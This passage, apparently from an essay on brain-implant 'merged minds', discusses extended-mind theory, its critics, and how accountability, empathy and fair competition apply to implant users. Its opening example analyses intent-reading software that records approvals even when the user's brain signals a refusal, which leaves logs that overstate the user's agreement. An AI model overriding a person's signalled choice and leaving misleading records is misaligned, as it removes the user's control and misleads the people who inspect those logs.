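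The interface might also guess what the person wants. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" for such devices and to work with "limited and noisy signals". Suppose the software expects its user to approve 95% of proposals, and a signal from the brain is correct 80% of the time. If the signal indicates a refusal, there is still an 83% chance that the user meant to approve. Software that picks the likelier reading would therefore record an approval, and an inspector reading the log would see a user who agreed with nearly everything. Assuming the errors are independent, the signal would have to indicate a refusal three times in a row before the software recorded one.

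The artificial part may also have shaped the brain's preferences long before any test. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) draw on a theory of "System 0", in which AI filters and frames information before a person consciously deliberates. The theory has not yet been tested directly, but if it is right, a disconnection test could attribute to the brain a choice that years of filtering had largely determined.

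### Whether the artificial part belongs to the person

These tests assume that only the biological part is the person. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to reject that assumption in "The Extended Mind" (1998). In their best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up a museum's address in his notebook, as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside. They consider the notebook part of Otto's mind because he always has it, can use it easily, trusts it automatically and accepted its contents when he wrote them down.

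Clark and Chalmers also considered a video game player who might rotate a shape in her imagination, press a button to rotate it on the screen, or use a neural implant to rotate it. They thought all three methods could be equally cognitive.

On this view, an implant that is always available is at least as plausibly part of the person as Otto's notebook is. The 0.3% figure would then be a comparison between two parts of one person. A merged doctor whose artificial part chose the answer would have judged the case herself, so it would be a mistake to call her participation "apparent". Kitamura's ceiling would disappear too, because the implant's thinking would count as the person's own.

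Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a close connection to a thinking process doesn't make something part of that process. Otto also accepted each notebook entry when he wrote it, whereas an implant in a merged mind can produce judgments its owner has never considered. If the manufacturer can change those judgments with an overnight update, it is odd to call them simply the owner's.

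Gutoreva and colleagues accept the extended-mind view that AI should count as a functional part of the self, but they still want people to set goals and make value judgments. They warn of a "hollowed mind" that looks productive but has lost the independent judgment it needs to govern its tools.

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the connection between person and AI through mutual information, which measures how much one set of decisions reveals about another, or through how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. Mutual information can't show which side leads, because it is equally high whether the person copies the AI or the AI copies the person. Measuring disagreement requires a separate AI suggestion, which a fully merged mind might never produce. The researchers acknowledge that their framework has not been directly validated.

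The three kinds of demand can also depend on which process did the thinking, regardless of where philosophers draw the boundary of the mind. Accountability requires that a penalty affect the process that makes the decisions. If a merged lawyer fears prison but her artificial part settles 997 of every 1,000 decisions regardless of that fear, she is a moral crumple zone for her own implant. A court could order changes to the artificial part, much as regulators order a company to change its procedures. The whole mind would then be accountable even if the biological part did little, so the idea of an extended mind is easiest to accept for accountability.

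Fellow-feeling requires more, because the thinking has to draw on the experience of a being that can suffer and will die. Someone reading a memoir about grief, or asking a judge for mercy, may want the words to come from such a being. Clark and Chalmers don't settle whether an artificial part could have that experience. They argued mainly about thinking and belief, and allowed that conscious experience might depend on internal processes alone. A buyer who cares about this would need evidence that the artificial part is conscious, or that the biological part shaped the work.

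Status requires competitors to face comparable limits, regardless of what counts as part of each competitor. A motorcyclist who beats a sprinter doesn't earn the sprinter's admiration, even if the motorcycle feels like an extension of the rider's body. Organisers could ban implants or create a separate class in which everyone uses an identical artificial part. In that class, consistent differences in performance would come mainly from the biological parts, and nobody would have to be disconnected. But implants that adapt to their owners would soon stop being identical, so organisers would have to reset them before each event. Some competitors might no longer be able to function with a reset implant.
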